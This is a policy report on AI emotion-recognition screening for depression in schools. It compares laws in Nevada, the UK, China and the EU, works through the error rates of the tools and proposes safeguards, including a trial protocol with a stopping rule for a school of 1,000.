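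Nevada's *AB406* (Nevada Legislature, 2025) bars public schools from using AI to perform the mental health duties of a counsellor, psychologist or social worker. This rule took effect on 1 July 2025, according to PolicyRisk. Staff may still use AI to schedule appointments, manage records and organise notes (Adams, 2025, *Does Nevada ban AI therapists?*).

In April 2026, Nevada's superintendent of public instruction told districts that school mental health staff may use AI only to support administrative tasks (Wakefield, 2026, *Use of Artificial Intelligence by Specialized Instructional Support Personnel*). Deciding which pupils may be depressed is hard to describe as administration, whether the software analyses a face, a voice or an essay. A company therefore has little room to argue that its software only gives the counsellor a list of names and leaves her duties to her. The rule does not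 cover private schools.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the EU's ban. The most specific law for schools in England and Wales is the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, whose school provisions took effect in September 2013. Before a school processes a child's biometric information, it must notify the parents and get written consent from at least one of them. The child can refuse even if the parents agree, and the school must then offer another way to take part.

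These rules probably don't apply to mood screening, though they would suit it well. The act covers only systems that establish or verify who someone is, such as a fingerprint reader in a school canteen. A camera that estimated a girl's mood without recognising her wouldn't be covered. If the camera also recognised her face to match the score with her name, the school would need consent for the face recognition.

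General data protection law, which remains close to the EU's, fills some of the gap. A school that inferred that a pupil was depressed would be processing health data and would have to assess the risks before it began. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, enforces this duty. In 2024 it reprimanded Chelmer Valley High School in Essex for introducing facial recognition for canteen payments without first assessing the risks. The school had also assumed that parents agreed unless they objected.

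In October 2022, the regulator warned organisations against using emotion recognition and said it had yet to see a system that satisfied data protection requirements. The warning is not a ban, but a school that used such a system anyway would need good evidence that it met those requirements. A maker that claims its system can diagnose depression must also meet the UK's medical-device rules.

### China

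China has the clearest recent deployments, and it regulates the data they collect. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, treats biometric and health data as sensitive, along with all personal information about children under 14. An organisation needs consent from a parent or guardian to process these children's information. This rule would cover the younger middle-school pupils who wore the headbands in Guangping.

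The same law restricts cameras that collect images or identify people in public places. The cameras must be necessary for public security and have clear signs, and the operator needs each person's separate consent to use the images for any other purpose. It is debatable whether a school corridor counts as a public place. If it does, an ordinary security camera there could not also screen pupils for mood without this consent. The Anhui company promotes this use of existing cameras.

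China's rules on facial recognition, in force since June 2025, may not cover a system that only infers moods because, like the British act, they concern technology that identifies people.

China's mental health law prevents counsellors from diagnosing mental disorders, so a school counsellor may not diagnose a pupil whom the system flags. But government policy encourages screening. In 2023, the Ministry of Education and 16 other bodies told local authorities to assess the mental health of older primary pupils and all secondary pupils at least once a year. The plan did not require schools to use emotion recognition. It ran until 2025, and Guangping's programme suggests that the assessments have continued.

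Privacy law may not prevent schools from misusing the results. When the National Health Commission called for assessments of students' mental health, one specialist feared that schools would exclude students with "abnormal" results from exams or ask them to leave, according to Sixth Tone's *Call to Assess Students' Mental Health Sparks Privacy Concerns*.

### Place, purpose, data or product

The jurisdictions differ mainly in what brings their rules into play:

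| Rule | What it regulates | What it means for mood screening in schools | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | Place, and biometric data | Illegal, with narrow exceptions | In force since February 2025 |
| EU high-risk duties | Purpose | Would apply to a use that fell under an exception | Start December 2027, or August 2028 for devices |
| EU duty to inform people | Purpose | Same | In force since August 2026 |
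| GDPR | Data | Needs a special ground for health data | In force since 2018 |
| Medical-device laws in the EU, US and UK | Product | Checks if the maker claims to detect illness | In force |
| US children's online privacy rules | Data on under-13s | Parent's consent | Amended in 2025; most changes binding since April 2026 |
| US pupil survey law | Purpose | Parent's consent or a chance to opt out | In force |
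| Illinois therapy law | Purpose | Limits licensed professionals; effect on screening unclear | In force since August 2025 |
| Illinois screening law | Place | Schools must offer screening, by any suitable method | Starts in 2027–28 |
| Nevada school law | Place and purpose | Probably illegal in public schools | In force since July 2025 |
| UK school biometrics law | Data that identify a child | Probably does not apply | In force since 2013 |
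| China's personal information law | Data | Guardian's consent for under-14s | In force since November 2021 |

Each approach has a different gap. Medical-device law depends on the maker's claims, so a company can often avoid review by selling a "stress" score instead of a depression test. Laws on biometric data often apply only when a system identifies someone, and a mood detector can work without doing so. The EU's ban on emotion recognition in schools closes both gaps but doesn't cover software that analyzes pupils' writing. Nevada's rule does cover writing, because it depends on the function the software performs, but it doesn't apply to private schools or to an app that a teenager downloads at home.

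## Which safeguards have been proposed, and what would each prevent?

Where the law allows emotion-recognition screening, a pupil's protection depends largely on the safeguards the school adopts. Researchers and international bodies have proposed many, including a second test and independent audits. Most would reduce the harm from false alarms or limit who sees the data. Few would help pupils whose problems the software misses, and none would correct an inaccurate model.

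### A camera first, then a questionnaire

Zhu and colleagues propose a three-step workflow for clinics and schools. A camera system screens everyone, the people it flags fill in a questionnaire, and psychiatrists use both results to decide what to do next. The camera should catch people who hide their distress or struggle to describe it, and the questionnaire should remove some of the camera's false alarms.

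The team tested the two tools on 98 outpatients at a hospital in Shenzhen, 75 of them aged 12 to 18. Psychiatrists interviewed the patients and judged 73 of the 98 to be at high risk of depression. Each patient also completed a 20-item questionnaire and sat still in front of a camera for about a minute while software analysed tiny movements of the head and neck. The Anhui company says its corridor cameras use the same kind of signal.

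The camera system had a sensitivity of 95.9 per cent but a specificity of only 4.0 per cent, because it flagged 94 of the 98 patients. About 74.5 per cent of the patients it flagged were at high risk, the same proportion as in the whole group, so picking patients at random would have done equally well. Zhu and colleagues report that the system's scores ranked patients better than the questionnaire did, so a higher threshold might work better, but it would need testing on new patients.

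The study's headline sensitivity of 98.6 per cent comes from a different rule, which counts a patient as positive if either tool is positive. The team did not test the workflow itself, but the published counts show how it would have performed:

| Rule | High-risk patients found, of 73 | Others wrongly flagged, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 70 | 24 |
| Questionnaire alone | 61 | 14 |
| Positive on either | 72 | 25 |
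| Camera first, then questionnaire | 59 | 13 |

The "either" rule cleared one person out of 98, and that person was at high risk. Compared with the questionnaire alone, the proposed workflow would have prevented one false alarm and missed two more high-risk patients.

The camera flagged 11 of the 12 high-risk patients whom the questionnaire missed, and Zhu and colleagues emphasise these 11 "silent patients". A system that flagged 96 per cent of people at random would also catch 11 or 12 of the 12. Under the workflow, the 11 would then take the same questionnaire, which would miss them again.

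The company that developed the system partly funded the study, employed three of the eight authors and helped prepare the paper. In a school of 1,000 where 100 pupils had depression, a camera with this accuracy would send about 960 pupils on to the questionnaire. A more specific first test would make the workflow more useful, but pupils it missed would still not be sent on to the questionnaire.

### A person checks every flag

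Many proposals require a trained person to review each flag before anyone acts on it. *The pediatric AI readiness framework*, which concerns AI in children's medicine, says that clinicians should supervise the software and be free to override it. In a school, this kind of review could keep staff from writing to a boy's parents about depression when he only has a cold.

*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes how a school can organise staff checks of an AI system's alerts. The system, an AI mentor, helped disadvantaged students with their learning and did not screen for depression, but it could raise alerts. Named supervisors reviewed the alerts, checked how urgent they were, began referrals under the school's safeguarding procedures and logged what they had done. However, Mohd Yaacob, Doheir and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled and comparator digital interventions for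 adolescent mental health (2020–2025)*, reviewed 19 studies of digital tools for young people and found inconsistent safeguarding procedures for minors.

A reviewer can also trust the computer too much, which psychologists call automation bias. In a school of 1,000, a voice tool like Kintsugi's would flag 310 pupils, including 239 without depression. Suppose a counsellor then talks to all 310. If she relies on her own judgement and clears four-fifths of the 239, 48 go on to an unnecessary assessment. If she defers to the score in half the cases, whatever the pupil tells her, the number rises to about 143. The counsellor's rates are invented, but they illustrate how a review can leave most false alarms uncorrected.

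The opposite mistake is also likely, because a tired counsellor may start to dismiss every flag after a few weeks in which three in four turn out to be wrong.

The school could reduce both mistakes by mixing some unflagged pupils into her list without telling her which they are. She would have to form her own view of every pupil on the list, and might find someone the software had missed. But only about 4 per cent of unflagged pupils would have depression, so a sample of 30 would probably include only one or two pupils with it.

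The checks also take about 103 hours for 310 pupils, at 20 minutes each including notes. A school with one overworked counsellor may have bought the software because it lacked those hours.

Software could save reviewers some pointless work by declining to score unclear recordings. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that does this and sets a statistical limit on the system's average error. Its experiments mostly used text. The average includes conversations the system declines to judge, so the error rate among the answers it gives can exceed the limit. The paper therefore recommends human review of high-stakes predictions, regular recalibration, and telling people they are being monitored. A school would also have to follow up with pupils who received no score, as with the Kintsugi tool's unclassified recordings.

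### What remains after the recordings are removed

Recordings of children talking about their saddest memories could do lasting harm if they leaked. Luo and colleagues, who organised the AdoDAS competition, therefore withheld the original audio and video from the teams. They instead shared measurements of each child's voice, face and movements, along with anonymised transcripts of the three open answers. Guardians had consented in writing and the pupils had assented.

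This prevents anyone who downloads the data from watching a child cry. But Luo and colleagues warn that it "does not establish anonymity or formal privacy", because the measurements and transcripts may still reveal a child's identity, school or background. Software can sometimes match the pitch and rhythm of a voice to another recording of the same person. A transcript could identify a child more simply, for instance by describing a grandfather's funeral and the football match the child missed to attend it.

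The 6,000 children came from 250 anonymised classes, an average of 24 per class. Someone who recognised one child's story and worked out which class it came from would have only about 23 other children to identify in that class. The training data also include questionnaire results, so recognising a child there could reveal how depressed the child had reported being.

Luo and colleagues call for tests of how much the measurements reveal about a child's identity. A tester could, for example, give software the measurements from one recording and have it search for the same child's other recordings among those of the 1,200 test children. Random guessing would pick the right child about once in 1,200 attempts, so a much higher success rate would mean that the measurements can help identify individual children.

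Removing the recordings prevents outside researchers from checking whether a model is responding to poor lighting or a noisy room. It protects pupils mainly from outsiders, because a school has to know whose score it is looking at to offer help.

### Keeping data on the device, deleting it and limiting its use

Zhu and colleagues' system analysed its video on the device as it was recorded. If the device then deletes the video, a data breach at the company cannot expose it. But the score still has to be sent to a counsellor, and a school should check that the company does not upload the video for "product improvement". Immediate deletion also prevents anyone from replaying a disputed recording, though a new conversation with the pupil is usually a better way to settle the dispute.

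*Addressing the Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues of Healthtech in Education* (Sumiya, Nishimura and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed checklist for schools. A group in Japan that included developers, a teacher, a school counsellor and university researchers identified 52 questions to settle when schools monitor pupils' health. Several are about who keeps the data, where and for how long, and whether a pupil can have them deleted. Each school or education authority decides its own answers.

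A sensible rule would set a different retention period for each kind of data. The school could delete a recording within a day of scoring it and a false flag soon after the counsellor clears the pupil. If a pupil enters treatment, the clinic needs to keep its own notes, but the school does not need the original score.

Sumiya and colleagues also ask for assurances that schools won't use the results to select pupils. *Contextualizing AI-Supported Emotion Regulation Through Sport and Exercise in Higher Education* warns that monitoring can become coercive if universities link emotional data to attendance, grades or discipline. For example, if a boy gets into a fight and the head teacher looks up his depression score, the score may make him seem unstable and lead to a harsher punishment, even though it isn't evidence of who started the fight.

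A ban on such reuse is easier to enforce if the school keeps the scores separate from behaviour records, gives only the counsellor and her deputy access, and logs every access. The school can do little about a teacher who remembers a flag, which is a good reason not to tell teachers about flags routinely.

The companies that supply these systems also need limits on how they use children's data. The *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025), issued by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU) with UNICEF, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child and others, calls for protection from commercial exploitation, including the use of children's data to train AI without consent. It also calls on organisations to collect only the data they need, encrypt it and audit how they handle it. A school can include these requirements in its contract with the supplier,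 along with a ban on marketing to pupils or their parents.

Better privacy may also lead pupils to answer more honestly. Sumiya and colleagues cite interviews about the Digital Health Contact, an online questionnaire in English schools that sends worrying answers to public health nurses. Pupils said its privacy helped them to be open about their health. They might not have the same trust in a camera that gave them no choice about what to reveal.

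### Audits, local tests and published errors

Independent auditors would look for faults that a vendor has missed or left out of its brochure, such as a specificity of 4 per cent or the same children in both the training and the test data. ITU and its co-signatories want companies to conduct regular audits and assess how their systems affect children's rights. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, goes further on software that predicts risk in child-welfare cases, proposing that such models stay out of live use until they have been independently audited.

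If a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. The same review suggests that technology platforms could fund, but not control, bodies that protect young people. Screening companies could pay for audits in the same way.

At a July 2026 workshop for 27 experts, including representatives of 14 businesses, some participants said companies had too little incentive to test products for child safety before launch. Testing costs money, delays sales and may uncover problems that expose the company to lawsuits, according to UNICEF's *From principles to practice* (2026). Fear of liability also discourages companies from publishing what they find. Participants suggested a credible safety label and disclosure in stages. More simply, education authorities can refuse to buy any product that lacks published error rates for adolescents.

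A good audit still cannot guarantee that a system will work in a particular school. Before anyone acts on the software's flags, a school could have clinicians interview 100 randomly chosen pupils and compare the results with the flags. If about 90 of the 100 had no depression, the school could estimate a specificity of 73.5 per cent to within about 9 percentage points. The other ten would be too few to measure sensitivity, so about eight schools would need to pool their results.

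After launch, the group of schools should publish how many pupils the system flagged, how many of those had depression, and how many unflagged pupils later turned out to have it. Figures for one small school could identify a pupil, especially if they separate boys from girls, so the schools should publish only combined figures.

### Appeals, incidents and a rule for stopping

A pupil who disagrees with a flag needs a quick way to challenge it. Sumiya and colleagues ask whether schools recognise a right not to be evaluated and have a way to correct mistakes. ITU and its partners call for complaint procedures that children can use. Someone who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal and correct any errors in every copy of the record, including any the company holds.

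Appeals mainly help pupils whom the software has wrongly flagged. Pupils it has missed may not know there is anything to challenge, so they need an easy way to ask for a conversation whatever their result.

Incident reporting records failures that error rates don't measure, such as an urgent message that nobody opened or a result sent to the wrong parents. Schools should report near misses as well, because another school using the same software may make the same mistake. Staff will be more willing to report them if the school's first response is to fix the procedure.

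A school also needs to decide in advance what results would make it stop using the tool. Otherwise, it can explain away each bad result after paying for the system. Suppose one pupil in ten has depression, and 23 per cent of flagged pupils should have it if the tool works as promised. Clinicians interview 100 flagged pupils chosen at random, and the school stops using the tool if 15 or fewer have depression. This rule has about a 3 per cent chance of stopping a tool that works as promised, and about a 96 per cent chance of stopping one that is no better than picking pupils at random.

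The school should stop the programme without waiting for 100 interviews after events such as a data leak, an urgent flag that nobody answered in time, or a software update that changes the scores. It should also pause the programme when flagged pupils are waiting too long for help, even if the software is working well.

### What UNICEF asks for, and what young people could decide

UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children*, updated in 2025, sets ten requirements for governments and companies. They include safety, privacy, fairness, accountability and the inclusion of children. UNICEF consulted experts, governments and civil society, and drew on a study of children and caregivers in 12 countries. The requirements are a useful list of what a school should consider, but are too general to determine how many false alarms are acceptable.

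UNICEF's *Child Centric AI* suggests first steps for organisations, such as naming who is responsible for each safeguard and carrying out a child impact assessment. A school's assessment should include pupils who will never need help, since they make up most of those screened.

In a 2025 paper, Löchner and colleagues imagine apps for people aged 15 to 25 that combine emotion recognition, phone sensors and users' own reports to provide early, personalised support. They want young people with experience of mental illness to help design the tools and share in decisions, with voting rights and a say over budgets. They also propose paying participants and covering their costs, so that poorer teenagers can afford to take part.

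Involving young people could prevent mistakes that adults would overlook. Pupils might point out that everyone can see who is leaving for the counselling room, or that a recorded question sounds like a trick. Löchner and colleagues argue that involvement also improves recruitment and reduces dropout, which can reach 85 per cent in digital self-help programmes. But a youth panel cannot tell from a demonstration whether a model is accurate, and its members may be more confident than the pupils most at risk. Companies at UNICEF's workshop were unsure how to involve children safely.

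Löchner and colleagues acknowledge risks in their own proposal. Repeatedly asking people about a symptom can make it worse, and some users may focus too much on being ill. The developers would also need large amounts of personal data from minors. The researchers therefore call for diverse training data, understandable models and continuous validation in real settings. Their apps would give feedback to the young person, so a school that sent the results to staff instead would need its pupils to agree to that quite different arrangement.

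### Should schools ban it or regulate it?

Supporters of a full ban can argue that a school has no right to infer what pupils feel, however accurate the software is. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (2026) describes proposals for new rights to mental privacy and mental integrity, which would protect people from technological intrusion into the mind. Sumiya and colleagues raise the related concern that pupils may learn to make the expressions that earn a good score. This could affect every pupil, including those the software never flags.

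A ban is also easier to enforce than a long list of safeguards. Inspectors can check whether a school has bought an emotion-recognition camera much more easily than whether a counsellor reviewed 310 flags with an open mind. The schools most tempted by the software often have the fewest staff to run the safeguards properly.

Those who prefer regulation to a ban worry about pupils whom existing methods miss. Kadirvelu and colleagues argue that phone-based monitoring in schools could reach adolescents who face stigma or have trouble getting help, although their own system did not analyse faces or voices. *Artificial intelligence as decision support for adolescent depression and anxiety* describes a plausible role for AI in recognising hidden risk and deciding who needs attention first, but concludes that current evidence "does not yet justify broad clinical deployment". A permanent ban could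 keep a much better future tool out of schools, and pupils who conceal their distress on questionnaires would lose the most.

A trial in ordinary schools would help settle the disagreement if it showed how many pupils with depression are identified by the recordings but missed by a questionnaire. Without such evidence, a ban on routine use is the better policy, with an exception for trials that pupils and parents freely join. If a trial found many such pupils, the objection about accuracy would weaken, and people would then have to weigh those pupils' health against the privacy of everyone recorded.

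A ban would still leave schools with digital tools that let pupils choose what to disclose. Sumiya and colleagues describe Japanese schools where pupils report their health and mood on tablets each day. A simple formula compares a pupil's latest report with his or her own recent average:

z = (today's score − 7-day average) ÷ 7-day standard deviation

If a girl's mood ratings averaged 4 out of 5 over the week, with a standard deviation of 0.5, a rating of 2.5 today would have a z-score of −3. A teacher could then ask how she was, without anyone having monitored her by camera.

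### A protocol for a school of 1,000

The following protocol is for a research trial of a voice tool, in a country where the law allows one. Every pupil who takes part also completes a depression questionnaire with a question about self-harm, so nobody's care depends on the recording alone. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 pupils and their parents agree. The school screens about 22 pupils a week for 36 weeks, in random order, so that its staff can keep up with the flags.

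| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Check the law, the audit and the error rates for adolescents | Head teacher and data protection officer | Before signing a contract |
| Agree the threshold and stopping rule | Local clinicians, after consulting pupils and parents | Before the first recording |
| Write to parents and ask for consent | Safeguarding lead | Four weeks before the first recording |
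| Explain the trial and ask for the pupil's assent in private | Counsellor | In the week before the pupil's recording |
| Record the pupil and give the questionnaire | Trained member of staff | Monday to Wednesday morning |
| Read the self-harm answers and see anyone at possible risk | Counsellor or named deputy | Before the pupil goes home that day |
| Delete the recording | Company, with written confirmation to the school | Within 24 hours |
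| Talk to every other pupil who is positive on either test | Counsellor | Within five school days |
| Tell the pupil about any referral, then call the parents | Counsellor | On the day she decides to refer |
| Assess referred pupils | Local clinic | Same day if urgent, otherwise within four weeks |
| Correct the record of a cleared pupil and delete the flag | Data protection officer | Within five school days |
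| Decide an appeal | Senior teacher not involved in the case | Within ten school days |
| Check that a referred pupil is getting help | Counsellor | Two weeks after referral, then monthly until treatment starts |
| Review errors, waits and incidents | Independent reviewer | Every month |

The letter to parents should say that about three in four of the voice tool's flags will probably be wrong and that the tool will miss roughly three in ten pupils with depression. Parents and pupils should be able to refuse to let the data be used for further research and still take part. The 200 pupils who are not in the trial can see the counsellor as usual, and teachers should keep referring anyone who worries them. If a parent may be the source of the danger, the safeguarding lead contacts social services or the police instead of calling home.

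If the screening tool is as accurate as Kintsugi's, the questionnaire is right 80 per cent of the time and the two tests' errors are independent, 372 of the 800 pupils would test positive on at least one. Following up with each of them would take about ten 20-minute conversations a week, or roughly three and a half hours.

Adding the voice tool to the questionnaire would find 11 more pupils with depression and raise 153 more false alarms, so only about 7 per cent of the pupils flagged only by the voice tool would have depression. If the tool mostly repeats what the questionnaire already shows, it would find fewer than 11 more.

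To apply the stopping rule, trial clinicians would offer an interview to the first 100 pupils the voice tool flags, including those the counsellor has cleared. At about seven flags a week, that would take around 15 weeks. If 15 or fewer have depression, the independent reviewer would end the recordings and the school would continue with the questionnaire. If the clinic's waiting time passes four weeks before then, the head teacher would pause new screening, and the counsellor would keep seeing the pupils already on her list.
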